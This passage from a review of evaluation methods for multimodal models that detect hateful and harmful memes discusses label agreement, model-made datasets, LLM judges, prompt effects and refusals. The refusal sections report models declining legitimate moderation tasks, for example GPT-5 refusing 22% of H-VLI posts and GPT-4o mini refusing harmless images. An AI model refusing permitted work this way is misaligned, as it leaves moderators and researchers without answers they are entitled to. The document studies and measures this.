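The datasets contain different posts and use different versions of kappa, so small differences in agreement between them mean little. Within each meme dataset, though, annotators agreed less on the more detailed questions. A model's low score on detailed categories may therefore partly reflect unreliable labels.

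High agreement shows that annotators applied the same rule, but that may not be the rule a platform cares about. *HateDay* (2024), which labelled tweets in several languages, had annotators follow strict guidelines and repeat a practice round until their agreement (alpha) reached 0.7. All three annotators then agreed on 93.4% of tweets. A team with different guidelines might reach equally high agreement on different labels. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2025) relabelled five meme datasets under one set of definitions and changed between 2% and 37% of the labels in each dataset. Agreement among its own annotators was 0.81 (kappa).

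Labels also depend on what annotators see. In *MuSeD* (2025), a set of Spanish videos, annotators agreed more about sexism when they had the speech, text and pictures together. Chu and colleagues showed annotators the human version of each scene before they labelled the animal version, so they knew which stereotype to look for. The models tested were not shown the human version. GPT-5.5 recognised 73.9% of 4,370 hateful images, and some of those it missed might also puzzle a person who hadn't seen the human version.

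### What a majority vote hides

Most test sets label each item by majority vote. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021) collected five crowd workers' votes on each of 10,753 tweets. The workers were unanimous on 42% of the tweets and split 4–1 on 29% and 3–2 on 28%. A random sample would probably have fewer splits, because the researchers deliberately included many tweets that divided a group of classifiers. Of the 3,368 tweets that the majority considered offensive, 1,389 had a 3–2 vote, so the label would have been reversed if one worker in the majority had voted differently.

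Many of the tweets that split annotators needed more context, expressed anger at nobody in particular, or contained rhetorical questions. Careless work doesn't seem to be the main reason for the splits, since Leonardelli and colleagues had already removed workers who did badly on tweets with clear answers. People also have different thresholds. In *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026), the share of English tweets that an annotator called sexist ranged from 10.5% to 93.0% across 348 people. Some of the range is due to each group of six labelling different tweets, but a tweet's label clearly depends on who is in its group.

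Accuracy gives the same weight to a label decided by a 3–2 vote as to one decided 5–0. In the data from Leonardelli and colleagues, individual votes matched the majority label only 83% of the time on average, even though each vote helped decide that label. A model with an accuracy of 0.83 on those tweets would therefore match the labels as often as the annotators did. Contradicting all five annotators would also be a more serious error than agreeing with two of them against the other three.

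One alternative to a single correct label is a soft label, which keeps the share of annotators who chose each answer. According to *BioSentinel at EXIST 2026* (2026), the EXIST competitions have made disagreement among annotators a core part of their scoring.

#### Scoring models against the spread of votes

Ruiz and colleagues propose a protocol for testing MLLMs that uses majority labels only where people mostly agree. They tested it on 300 of the posts that TikTok had removed, with five yes/no questions about each. Agreement between people, measured by alpha, was above their threshold of 0.667 for two questions: whether a post was political (0.81) and whether it concerned Saxony, the state holding the election (0.74). For these, they compared the model's majority answer over five runs with the human majority answer.

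The other three questions fell below the threshold: whether a post was light entertainment (0.55), whether it was intolerant (0.48), and whether it was thought-provoking entertainment (0.38). For these, the researchers compared the share of runs in which the model answered yes with the share of annotators who did, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the two shares. If three of five annotators call a post intolerant, a model that answers yes in all five runs gets (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, and one that answers yes in three runs gets a perfect 0. The researchers also used Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions, which ranked the models in almost the same order.

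| Model | F1, political | F1, Saxony | Brier, intolerant | Brier, light | Brier, thought-provoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72B | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

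Lower Brier scores are better, unlike F1 scores. On intolerance, the question closest to hate speech, the medium-sized model in each family matched the human votes best. Qwen's 7B model did so despite having the worst F1 scores in the table. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them too confident, so they give the same answer in every run even when people disagree. But on the two entertainment questions, the largest Qwen model was the best of all six.

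A program that always answered 0.5 would get a Brier score of at most 0.25, because the human share is never more than 0.5 away. The largest Gemma model scored worse than 0.25 on intolerance, and no model did much better than that on thought-provoking entertainment. A model could also get a good score without recognising which posts divide people. If annotators considered most of the posts tolerant, it would only have to answer yes rarely. Comparing each model with a program that always gives the average human share would test for this.

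### M3: labels from three models

*Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* introduced M3, a set of 2,455 memes with their accompanying posts, in March 2026. Of these, 1,400 come from 4chan's politics board, 529 from the Chinese platform Weibo and 526 from X. Models did much of the labelling:

1. Software collected 3.8 million pairs of images and posts from early 2024. Filters for missing, very short or very long text, among other things, reduced these to 535,471.
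2. Three MLLMs (GLM-4v-flash, a LLaVA-1.6 model and Qwen2.5-VL-7B) labelled memes as hateful or normal and sorted the hateful ones into eight categories, such as race, politics and health.
3. A program called the arbiter accepted labels on which the models largely agreed. It sent the others to people, who saw the models' answers as suggestions. The researchers excluded memes that remained ambiguous, leaving 3,179.
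4. GPT-4o drafted a short reason for each hateful label, such as "insult Black people", and people edited it.
5. Three graduates voted for or against each result. The researchers discarded memes with only one vote in favour.

In a check of 200 memes that the models had labelled unanimously, at least two graduates approved the label for 197. But approving a label is easier than choosing the same one independently, as Borenstein and colleagues found when they reviewed a model's misinformation labels.

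The researchers then tested eight MLLMs, zero-shot, on detecting hate, choosing categories and giving reasons. The table covers the first two tasks.

| Model | Accuracy, meme only | Accuracy, with post | Category macro-F1, meme only | Category macro-F1, with post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.903 | 0.865 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.868 | 0.860 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.863 | 0.855 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
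| GLM-4.1V-9B | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.762 | 0.748 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini-3 | 0.670 | 0.734 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 0.665 | 0.595 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.537 | 0.537 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The smallest LLaVA model called every meme hateful, which is right for 1,318 of the 2,455.

#### Does the ranking reward agreement with the labeller?

Qwen2.5-VL-7B came first in hate detection, but it was also one of the three models that wrote the labels, so its lead may partly reflect agreement with itself. The study doesn't test for this, and some of its results point the other way. The models had the posts when they labelled the memes as hateful or normal, so Qwen should agree with itself most when it has the posts again, but it did worse with them than without. GPT-4o, which wrote none of these labels, was only four points behind on memes alone and one point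 behind with posts. The researchers could settle the question by having people label a random sample without seeing any model's answers, then scoring all eight models on it.

#### What the posts added

Adding the post lowered hate-detection accuracy for five of the eight models, left it unchanged for one and raised it for two. Category scores fell for every model except the two LLaVA versions. The researchers conclude that MLLMs struggle to combine a meme with its context.

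The labelling instructions may also help explain the lower category scores. The prompt for choosing categories told the models to use the content of the image, so if the post pointed to an additional category, a model that used the post correctly would lose marks. The hate results are harder to explain this way because the prompt for labelling hate included the post.

Gemini-3 improved the most when given the posts, mainly on 4chan. With the posts, it caught 755 of the 1,062 hateful 4chan memes, up from 523 without them, but its false alarms rose from 39 to 122 (counts calculated from the published scores). Slurs are common in 4chan posts, so the text may often make the answer obvious.

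On Weibo, Gemini-3 caught 21 of the 124 hateful memes with the post (16.9% recall) and 16 without it (12.9%). With the post, it made no false alarms and its accuracy was 0.805, compared with 0.766 for always answering "normal". Qwen3-VL-8B caught 67% of the same hateful memes with the post.

Gemini-3 may have been too cautious or weak at reading Chinese memes. Like the models tested on HarMeme, it may also have used a narrower definition than the labellers. The study cites the United Nations' definition, which concerns attacks on people for who they are, but M3's hateful memes include one that satirises Europe's dependence on the United States and one that spreads a conspiracy theory about vaccine deaths. Hateful Weibo posts often mention countries, so many of the disputed memes there could also fall outside that definition.

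#### Scoring the reasons

We learn little about the models from the third task. Its main measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count words shared with the reference reason, so "mock African Americans" gets almost no credit when the reference is "insult Black people". No model scored above 2.2 out of 100 on BLEU. BERTScore, which compares meanings using a language model's vectors, gives high scores too easily. Every model scored between 95 and 98, including the one that labelled every meme hateful. GPT-4o had drafted the reference reasons but gained no obvious advantage, as Gemini-3 scored higher on ROUGE.

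### MemeCF and the effect of filtering

MemeCF (September 2026), which Sharma and Patil published with their MemePIVOT classifier, relies on models even more. Its 9,895 memes come from six older datasets and cover harm, hate and sarcasm. GPT-5.5 gave each meme a new label, named the detail that decided the label, and proposed a small change that would reverse it. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash checked the results, and Sharma and Patil kept only those with a confidence of at least 0.9. People then removed memes that were ambiguous or otherwise unreliable.

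M3 and MemeCF both combine models with human review. For M3, reviewers could choose a different label when the models disagreed, but Sharma and Patil describe the human review of MemeCF only as a way to remove memes.

About a third of MemeCF's harm memes come from HarMeme, where GPT-5.5 often disagreed with the human labels, so the new labels probably reflect a different idea of harm. In one MemeCF example, a matchstick figure kicks a cigarette. The meme is labeled "harmful" because the cigarette refers to smoking, although the picture could easily be read as an anti-smoking message. The label passed checks by three other models and a human review, so agreement among models doesn't guarantee that a label is sensible.

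Removing ambiguous items makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also changes what the test measures. Suppose a model is right on 95% of 700 clear memes and 60% of 300 ambiguous ones. Removing the ambiguous memes raises its accuracy from 84.5% to 95% without any change to the model. Botelho and colleagues found that all of their models did better on tweets that annotators agreed on. A platform still has to decide what to do with ambiguous posts. Leonardelli and colleagues argue for including more ambiguous items in test sets.

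Filtering by models can also make the test favour models that share the labellers' errors. If GPT-5.5 mislabels a meme, the filter may remove it when a checking model detects the mistake, but the meme can stay in with the wrong label if all the models make the same mistake.

A filtered set can still be hard for some models. Four smaller open MLLMs, tested zero-shot, reached accuracies of only 0.59 to 0.70 on MemeCF's hate memes and 0.54 to 0.63 on its harm memes. Those scores could mean either that the models understand the memes less well or that they classify harm differently from GPT-5.5. Sharma and Patil could have learned more by keeping the rejected memes as a separate test set and reporting scores on both sets.

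### Models as judges of explanations

An explanation has no single correct wording, so counting the words it shares with a reference answer works badly. Human grading is slow. *MemeArena* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a panel of models to compare explanations. For each of 750 harmful memes from Hateful Memes, HarMeme and MAMI, GPT-4o invented three viewers whose backgrounds were closely related, somewhat related or unrelated to the meme's subject, and wrote a task from each viewer's perspective. Fifteen multimodal language models then explained how the memes could cause harm.

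The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2, Step-1o and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which were also among the models being evaluated. They first built a shared guideline for each meme. In each round, a randomly chosen judge revised the guideline using another model's explanation. The judges then compared pairs of explanations on accuracy, relevance, correct background facts, conciseness and how well they followed instructions.

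About 6,000 comparisons produced a rating for each model, as in chess. With ratings R_a and R_b, the predicted probability that model a beats model b is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400))

Gemini 2 came first with a rating of 1,448, followed by Qwen2.5-VL-32B with 1,308, so Gemini should win about 69% of their comparisons. In a later run with more models, Gemini 2.5 came first. GPT-4o came sixth in the original run with 1,054, although it had the highest accuracy of the fifteen models at detecting harmful memes on all three source datasets. All of these models are now old, but this difference suggests that detecting harm and explaining it are separate skills, at least according to these judges' ratings.

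#### How far to trust the judges

A model used as a judge may rate its own writing more highly. When each MemeArena judge used its own explanation as the guideline, Qwen ranked itself higher and Gemini 2 lower than the panel did. Chen and colleagues measured how closely each judge's ranking matched the panel's joint ranking, with 1 meaning identical. Qwen scored 0.68 with its own explanation and 0.97 with the shared guideline.

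Other studies disagree about how common this bias is. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), when judges weren't told which model wrote each text, Gemini chose its own 45% of the time, while the other judges chose Gemini's only 7% to 12% of the time. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) warns that many measurements confuse such bias with real differences in quality, since a model that writes the best answer is right to choose it. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of judges favouring their own model family. In MemeArena, two judges ranked first and second, but the other two ranked sixth and eighth, so being a judge didn't guarantee a high rank.

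The shared guideline makes the judges more consistent, but not necessarily correct. Chen and colleagues compared the panel's decisions with those of human experts on 50 pairs of explanations, and the two agreed on 68%. Guessing would agree with the experts about half the time, and with so few pairs the true figure could plausibly be from 54% to 79%. That level of agreement may be enough to separate the strongest models from the weakest, but it is weak evidence for how models with similar ratings rank.

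MemeArena's ranking also cannot show whether a model sees harm in innocent memes, because every meme in it is harmful and the models are instructed to explain the harm. A model that can invent a harmful reading of any innocent joke would not rank lower for it, but it would cause wrongful removals if a platform used it for moderation.

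## Prompts, context and refusals

A model's score depends partly on how the tester runs it, even when the posts and reference labels stay the same. *PEST* (Rizwan, Swain and colleagues, 2026) lists three methods that use GPT-4o on Hateful Memes, with macro-F1 scores of 0.70, 0.73 and 0.80. Some of that spread may come from different samples of memes or versions of GPT-4o, but it is wider than many of the gaps between models.

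### The wording of the policy

A tester who puts a policy into a prompt has to choose its wording, layout and language. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) warns that replacing paragraphs with bullet points, or even changing the punctuation, can noticeably alter a model's output. *Case as Judge* (2026) notes that minor edits to a policy can change the decision on the same post.

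*Zero shot VLMs for hate meme detection* (Rizwan, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of adding to a prompt by trying eight prompts on five small open MLLMs. The table gives macro-F1 for three of the models on 500 memes from Hateful Memes.

| The prompt contains | LLaVA-1.5, 7B | LLaVA-1.5, 13B | IDEFICS, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two possible labels | 0.333 | 0.523 | 0.488 |
| Labels and definitions | 0.468 | 0.575 | 0.334 |
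| Labels and the meme's text | 0.463 | 0.526 | 0.576 |
| Labels, definitions and text | 0.504 | 0.583 | 0.413 |
| All of these, plus a request for an explanation | 0.600 | 0.365 | 0.382 |

Adding definitions to the prompt helped both LLaVA models and hurt IDEFICS. IDEFICS ranked first when the prompt added only the meme's text and last when it added only the definitions. Testing with a single prompt would have shown a clear winner, but which model won would have depended on the prompt.

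These models date from 2023, and newer ones may be steadier. In *ExPO-HM* (2025), GPT-4o mini rated explanations of hateful memes from 0 to 10, and paraphrasing its instructions changed each system's average rating by at most 0.2. But individual decisions can change even when the average is stable. If a new wording corrects five answers and makes five correct ones wrong, accuracy stays the same but ten users get a different decision.

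The language of the prompt can matter more than its phrasing. In *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested models on memes in six languages, with instructions either in English or in the language of the meme. GPT-4o mini's average macro-F1 was 0.621 with English instructions and 0.553 with native-language ones. Most of the drop comes from Arabic, where the score fell from 0.655 to 0.316. Only 13% of the Arabic memes are hateful, so always answering "not hateful" would score about 0.47. Wang and colleagues found that native-language instructions made the model overreact to individual words, which is consistent with the low Arabic score.

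Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose by seven points on German memes and fell by eight on Italian ones. These changes nearly cancel out, so its averages are similar, at 0.663 and 0.671. The researchers recommend native-language prompts, but four of the six models in their main table did worse with them on average when the prompt contained no examples.

### The text on the image

The tester can let the model read the words on a meme or supply a transcription. *Detecting and Understanding Hateful Contents in Memes Through Captioning and Visual Question-Answering* (2025) argues for a separate transcription step because it gives consistent, controllable input. However, the test then no longer shows whether the model can read the words by itself.

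Supplied text can also contain mistakes. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that the transcriptions distributed with MAMI include misread words, watermarks and timestamps. Its researchers retranscribed the whole set with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The effect of supplying a meme's transcribed text on accuracy differs between models. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models*, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 0.769 to 0.729 on the 2,000 memes of the Hateful Memes competition's final test and raised Gemini Pro Vision's from 0.707 to 0.714. GPT-4o therefore led by six points without the transcriptions and by less than two with them. On the earlier 1,000-meme test set, GPT-4o lost only half a point, so the size of the effect is uncertain even for one model.

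Translating the text first adds another risk. Scores generally fell when Wang and colleagues gave models machine-translated captions with the original images. In one Arabic meme about a couple's argument, someone complains, roughly, "You made me hate girls." Arabic speakers would take this as harmless exaggeration, but the literal English looks like hatred of women.

### The output format

A model can do worse on a yes/no question than on the seemingly harder task of choosing a category. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces H-VLI, a test set of 1,178 posts, many with captions written by language models. In the 169 hardest posts, the image and text together mean something different from what each suggests separately. GPT-5-mini got 83 of these posts right when choosing from six options (five kinds of hate, or none), but 21 when asked only whether a post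 was hateful.

A model that picks the right category has also answered the yes/no question, so the second score should have been at least as high as the first. Perhaps the list of categories led the model to consider possibilities it otherwise skipped. GPT-4o's two scores were much closer, at 109 and 104. Each figure comes from a single run, but the drop for GPT-5-mini is too large to be chance. A tester who needs only a yes or no could still ask for a category and convert the answer.

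Asking for an explanation also has unpredictable effects. In the 2024 table above, it raised the smaller LLaVA model's score by almost ten points and lowered the larger one's by 22. Sharma and Patil instead ruled out explanations on HarMeme by allowing only a 0 or a 1.

Some replies won't fit the requested format, whatever it is. Sun and colleagues reran those items, while Wang and colleagues excluded them. Exclusion is harmless when it affects fewer than 0.5% of answers, as it did for Wang and colleagues. But in the 2024 study, some combinations of model and prompt produced a usable label for fewer than 90% of memes.

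### Examples in the prompt

A tester usually can't retrain a closed model such as GPT-4o or inspect its internal vectors. PEST works around this by using a separate encoder to find labelled memes that resemble the one in question:

1. The image encoder SigLIP converts the test meme and every training meme into vectors.
2. A program calculates the cosine similarity between the test meme's vector t and each training meme's vector f, which is t·f / (|t||f|). It picks the two, four or eight training memes with the highest values.
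3. Small fine-tuned models add a caption to each example, an explanation of its label and, for hateful memes, a message telling the user why not to post it. (For Hateful Memes, people had already written the explanations.)
4. GPT-4o receives the definitions, the examples with their labels and added texts, and the test meme with a caption and its transcribed words. It returns a label, an explanation and, if needed, a message to the user.

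The table gives macro-F1 with no examples and with eight.

| Model | Hateful Memes, none | Hateful Memes, eight | MAMI, none | MAMI, eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.7589 | 0.8025 | 0.8633 | 0.8907 |
| InternVL3, 8B | 0.6510 | 0.7033 | 0.6753 | 0.7525 |
| Pixtral, 12B | 0.6783 | 0.7245 | 0.7331 | 0.7499 |

GPT-4o gained 4.4 points on Hateful Memes and 2.7 on MAMI, and statistical tests suggest that neither gain is due to chance. The gains seem to come from the examples themselves, because removing the texts that the small models had written hardly changed GPT-4o's classification score on Hateful Memes, although its explanations got worse. Replacing SigLIP with either of two other encoders changed GPT-4o's scores with eight examples by less than two points.

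The study doesn't compare similar examples with randomly chosen ones, so it can't show how much the similarity matters. Hateful Memes also contains near-copies with the same picture and opposite labels, and the researchers did not remove near-duplicates between the training and test memes. If a test meme's near-copy is in the training set, the search by picture will probably find it and give it to GPT-4o with its label. This could help GPT-4o classify the test meme, but a platform wouldn't have a labelled near-copy of a new meme.

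A few examples can also lower a model's score. Two examples lowered Pixtral's score on MAMI from 0.733 to 0.659, and it took eight to raise it slightly above 0.733. InternVL3 did better on Hateful Memes with four examples (0.734) than with eight. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that a single example per label, chosen by native speakers, raised GPT-4o mini's score with Arabic instructions from 0.316 to 0.716, probably by correcting how the model interpreted the labels.

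With eight examples, PEST costs about 0.4 cents and takes six to seven seconds per meme.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Telling a model to reason before it answers made little difference in the PEST experiments. GPT-4o scored about 0.767 on Hateful Memes with a step-by-step prompt and 0.759 with a plain one, a difference of roughly eight memes.

Sun and colleagues got a larger effect by splitting the reasoning between roles. Their system, ARCADE, uses one copy of a model to argue that a post is hateful, another to defend the post, and a third to decide. With Qwen3-VL-Plus in all three roles, accuracy over the six categories rose from 0.706 to 0.800.

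ARCADE's gain came almost entirely from posts where the image or text looked hateful but the other part made it harmless, such as a caption condemning the picture above it. Accuracy on these posts rose from 0.343 to 0.774, while accuracy on the easiest posts fell from 0.922 to 0.875. The size of ARCADE's gain therefore depends on how many posts of each type a test contains. On Hateful Memes, the same model gained only about four points.

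Many recent models reason before answering anyway, and the tester sets how much, as Sharma and Patil did on HarMeme.

### Sampling, repeated runs and model versions

A model can give different answers to the same prompt because it chooses each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The PEST experiments set it to 0.001, which makes answers nearly repeatable. Rizwan, Bhaskar and colleagues used 0.8 or 1.0 in 2024 because their models did worse at lower settings.

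Repeating a test shows how much its results vary by chance. *Demystifying Hateful Content* (2025) reports the mean and standard deviation over five runs for trained meme classifiers. Sun and colleagues generally ran each test once, which makes their smaller differences hard to interpret. ARCADE's accuracy was 0.780, 0.777, 0.800 and 0.778 with one, two, three and four rounds of debate. They conclude that three rounds are best, but this irregular pattern could easily be noise.

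Repeated runs also need a rule for combining the answers. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) counts a refusal only if the model refuses in all three runs. If a model refuses a given prompt 80% of the time, independently in each run, this rule records a refusal only 51% of the time (0.8³).

Companies update models under the same name, so the name alone doesn't identify what the tester ran. *ExPO-HM* gives a dated version, gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) points out that the provider's own instructions take priority over the rules a moderator puts in the prompt, so the same prompt may work differently in another service.

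A newer version of a model can refuse more often than an older one. On H-VLI, GPT-5 refused 261 of the 1,178 posts (22%), while GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini refused none.

### Refusals

A refusal happens when a model declines to answer or a safety filter blocks the request. Moderation tests tend to trigger refusals because they consist largely of offensive material. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) calls it a false refusal when a model turns down a legitimate task, such as making a hateful post less toxic.

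#### Finding them

Refusals are easy to miscount. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that some arrive as ordinary text and others as error codes. The Chinese model DeepSeek often responded to correctly formatted requests with an "invalid request" error and the message "Content Exists Risk". Testing software could wrongly record this as a technical fault and discard the item.

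Replies can also fall between an answer and a refusal. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) separates complete refusals, partial refusals (which contain an objection but still help), full answers, and irrelevant or nonsensical output. Searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" misses some of these distinctions. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that a language model detected refusals better than keyword matching.

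Word lists can misclassify refusals as offensive. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), software split "can't" into "can" and "t". Because "can" appears in HurtLex, a dictionary of offensive words, the software counted every refusal as containing offensive language.

#### GPT-4o mini on Hateful Memes

Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, gave GPT-4o mini 500 memes from the Hateful Memes training set. They defined hate in the prompt and asked the model to analyse the image, the text and their combination, then give a confidence score and a label. After excluding three invalid items and ten replies their program couldn't read, they had 487 results, including 144 refusals.

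To find the cause of the refusals, the researchers sent each of the 144 images again without the meme's text and asked only for an analysis of the image. The model refused 72 again, and they attributed those refusals to the image. It analysed the other 72, so they attributed the original refusals of those memes to the text.

Some triggers were predictable, such as photographs of Adolf Hitler and captions containing slurs. Others were harmless, including a stock photograph of a man in a suit, a Pride parade, a group of Ethiopian Jews, and a popular meme picture of Leonardo DiCaprio. One harmless meme about India's development since independence triggered a refusal only when its caption was included.

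Selvanayagam and Kurti call this a "unimodal bottleneck". In their account, one filter checks the image and another checks the text, and either can block the request before the model interprets the two together. A picture could therefore be blocked even if the model is able to recognise that the caption makes it harmless. This would bring back the weakness that Hateful Memes was designed to expose, which is judging image and text separately.

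The experiment supports part of this by showing that an image alone can trigger a refusal. The evidence about text is weaker because the researchers never sent the captions alone. Some of those 72 refusals could have come from the combination of image and text, or from the original prompt, which mentioned hate, unlike the follow-up. The test also can't distinguish a separate filter from a model that has learned to refuse.

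GPT-5's refusals on H-VLI don't fit the explanation very well. It refused only one of about 360 completely harmless posts, but 34 of about 100 whose image and text were harmless separately and hateful together. Filters that check image and text separately should treat those two groups alike. However, many captions in the second group allude to stereotypes, which a text filter might catch, and GPT-5 may not work the way GPT-4o mini does.

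The refusal rate also depends on the set-up. Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini on Hateful Memes, and fewer than 0.5% of its answers were unusable, compared with a 30% refusal rate in Selvanayagam and Kurti's study. Wang and colleagues asked for a label rather than a long analysis, and the model version or the provider's settings may also have differed. ARCADE reduced GPT-5's refusals from 261 to 77 by asking the model to judge a debate about each post.

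#### How refusals distort the score

Selvanayagam and Kurti conclude that GPT-4o mini flags memes too aggressively, based on 113 correct flags and 104 false alarms. They say these counts exclude refusals, but the four cells of their results table add up to 487, a total that includes refusals. They write in an appendix that they counted every refusal as "hateful". If the table follows that rule, 144 of the 217 flags are refusals, and the model called only 73 memes hateful. The published figures don't show how many of those 73 were correct, so the low precision may be mostly due to the scoring rule.

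A made-up example shows how much the rule can matter. Suppose a test has 100 memes, of which 40 are hateful. Model A refuses to label 20 of the 100, 14 hateful and 6 harmless. It labels 72 of the other 80 correctly, including 23 of the 26 hateful ones. Model B answers everything and gets 82 right, including 32 of the 40 hateful memes.

| Treatment of A's refusals | A's accuracy | B's accuracy | A's recall | B's recall | More accurate |
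|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 72/80 = 0.90 | 0.82 | 23/26 = 0.88 | 0.80 | A |
| Counted as errors | 72/100 = 0.72 | 0.82 | 23/40 = 0.58 | 0.80 | B |
| Counted as "hateful" | 86/100 = 0.86 | 0.82 | 37/40 = 0.93 | 0.80 | A |

The last row depends on which memes A refuses. If 6 of the 20 were hateful instead of 14, and A still got 72 of the others right, its accuracy would be 0.78, lower than B's.

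Dropping the refusals also means that the two models are scored on different memes. Suppose B was right on 73 of the 80 memes that A answered and on 9 of the 20 that A refused. B's accuracy on the shared memes is then 0.91, slightly better than A's 0.90. A looks eight points better in the first row only because it refused the hard memes.

Sun and colleagues excluded refusals when scoring models on H-VLI, which put GPT-5 first among nine MLLMs given a single prompt, with an accuracy of 0.805 over the six categories. Counting its 261 refusals as errors lowers its accuracy to 0.626 and puts it eighth. GPT-5 refused 78 of the 169 hardest posts. Counting refusals as "hateful" in a yes/no test would also be unreliable, since 109 of the 261 refused posts were harmless.

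How to score a refusal depends on what a platform would do with it. A refusal counts as a "hateful" label if the platform would remove the post, and as a "harmless" label if it would leave the post up. If the platform would pass the post to a person, the tester should report the model's accuracy on the posts it answered and the share it refused. Testers who don't have a particular platform in mind should report the number of refusals separately for hateful and harmless posts, so that readers can calculate whichever score they need.

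### What to report

Published studies often leave out something that another team would need. The PEST paper gives its prompt, temperature and output limit, but no dated version of GPT-4o. It also uses 983 memes from Hateful Memes and 945 from MAMI, although both test sets have 1,000, and doesn't explain the difference. To make a test repeatable, a report should state:

- the full prompt, including the policy, its language, and any transcription or post supplied with the image (adding the post changed most models' scores on M3)

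- the dated model version, the service used, the date of the run, and any safety settings
- the temperature, reasoning effort, output limit and number of runs, with the spread of scores between runs
- the number of examples in the prompt, where they came from, and how the tester chose them
- how the software turned replies into labels, and what it did with replies it couldn't read
- how many items the tester used, and why any are missing
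- the number of refusals for each reference label, and how the score counts them

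## Checking that the model understood the post

A well-documented test can still overstate how well a model understood the posts. *XFacta* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 240 posts from X, half of them misleading. Without a search tool, the model flagged 94% of the posts with out-of-context images, but it also flagged 49% of the genuine posts, so much of its success came from a tendency to flag posts whether or not they were misleading. When the researchers gave it search results for each post's text, it wrongly flagged about 3% of the genuine posts but caught 77% of those with out-of-context images. The researchers think that confirming the text led the model to accept the image too.

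Scoring the genuine posts separately exposes a model that flags everything. Other shortcuts can raise the score on both kinds of post, so testers need different ways to find them.

### Removing the image or the text

The simplest check is to delete one part of every post and score the model again. If the score barely changes, either the test doesn't need that part or the model can't use it.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *RealFactBench*, ran this check on claims that came with images. The models, now old, could answer "unknown".

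| Model | Macro-F1, text only | Macro-F1, text and image | "Unknown", text only | "Unknown", text and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.51 | 0.57 | 40% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.56 | 36% | 29% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.52 | 0.64 | 30% | 18% |

All three models did better with the images, Claude by the most. Some of the gain may come from answering more of the claims.

A classifier can often recognise a hateful video without its pictures. On HateMM, the set of BitChute videos, *Towards a Robust Framework for Multimodal Hate Detection* (2025) reports that a trained classifier reached an F1 of 0.786 from text alone and 0.848 from text, sound and pictures together. The paper considers the same check unworkable for memes because a meme needs both its words and its picture. But a tester would run the check to find out whether that is true of a particular set of memes. The check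 is difficult in practice because a meme's words are part of its picture, so the tester has to paint them out for the image-only version and transcribe them for the text-only one.

### Which posts need both parts

In *Unveiling Modality Bias*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for individual items that can be judged from the text or the image alone. A post saying "Adolf Hitler comes back to life" is false whatever picture accompanies it, and a picture of an absurdly fat cat is recognizably fake whatever the caption. They call this modality bias, and used three measures to try to detect it automatically in two misinformation datasets, Fakeddit and MMFakeBench.

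**Modality benefit** compares three trained detectors, which see only the image, only the text, or both. A correct answer earns one point (V) for a single-part detector and two for the combined one, and a wrong answer earns nothing. A formula from game theory, the Shapley value, then divides the credit:

φ_image = ½[V(image) + V(both) − V(text)]

φ_text = ½[V(text) + V(both) − V(image)]

If only the text-only detector is wrong, the image gets a value of 1.5 and the text gets 0.5, so the item depends more on its image. An item with equal values is "balanced".

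**Modality flow** uses the internals of an MLLM, MiniCPM-V 2.6, to estimate how strongly the image tokens and the text tokens influence its answer. An item counts as balanced if their shares of influence differ by less than 0.25.

**Modality causal effect** separates the main object in the picture and the main words in the text from the rest. It blanks out these pieces in turn to estimate how much of the verdict comes from the image alone, the text alone, or their combination. It then classifies the item by the largest effect.

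The final label is the majority vote of the three measures. To check it, three people labelled 300 items from each set.

| Set and method | Leans on image | Balanced | Leans on text | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakeddit, people | 15% | 75% | 10% | – |
| Fakeddit, automatic vote | 10% | 78% | 12% | 79% |
| MMFakeBench, people | 13% | 74% | 13% | – |
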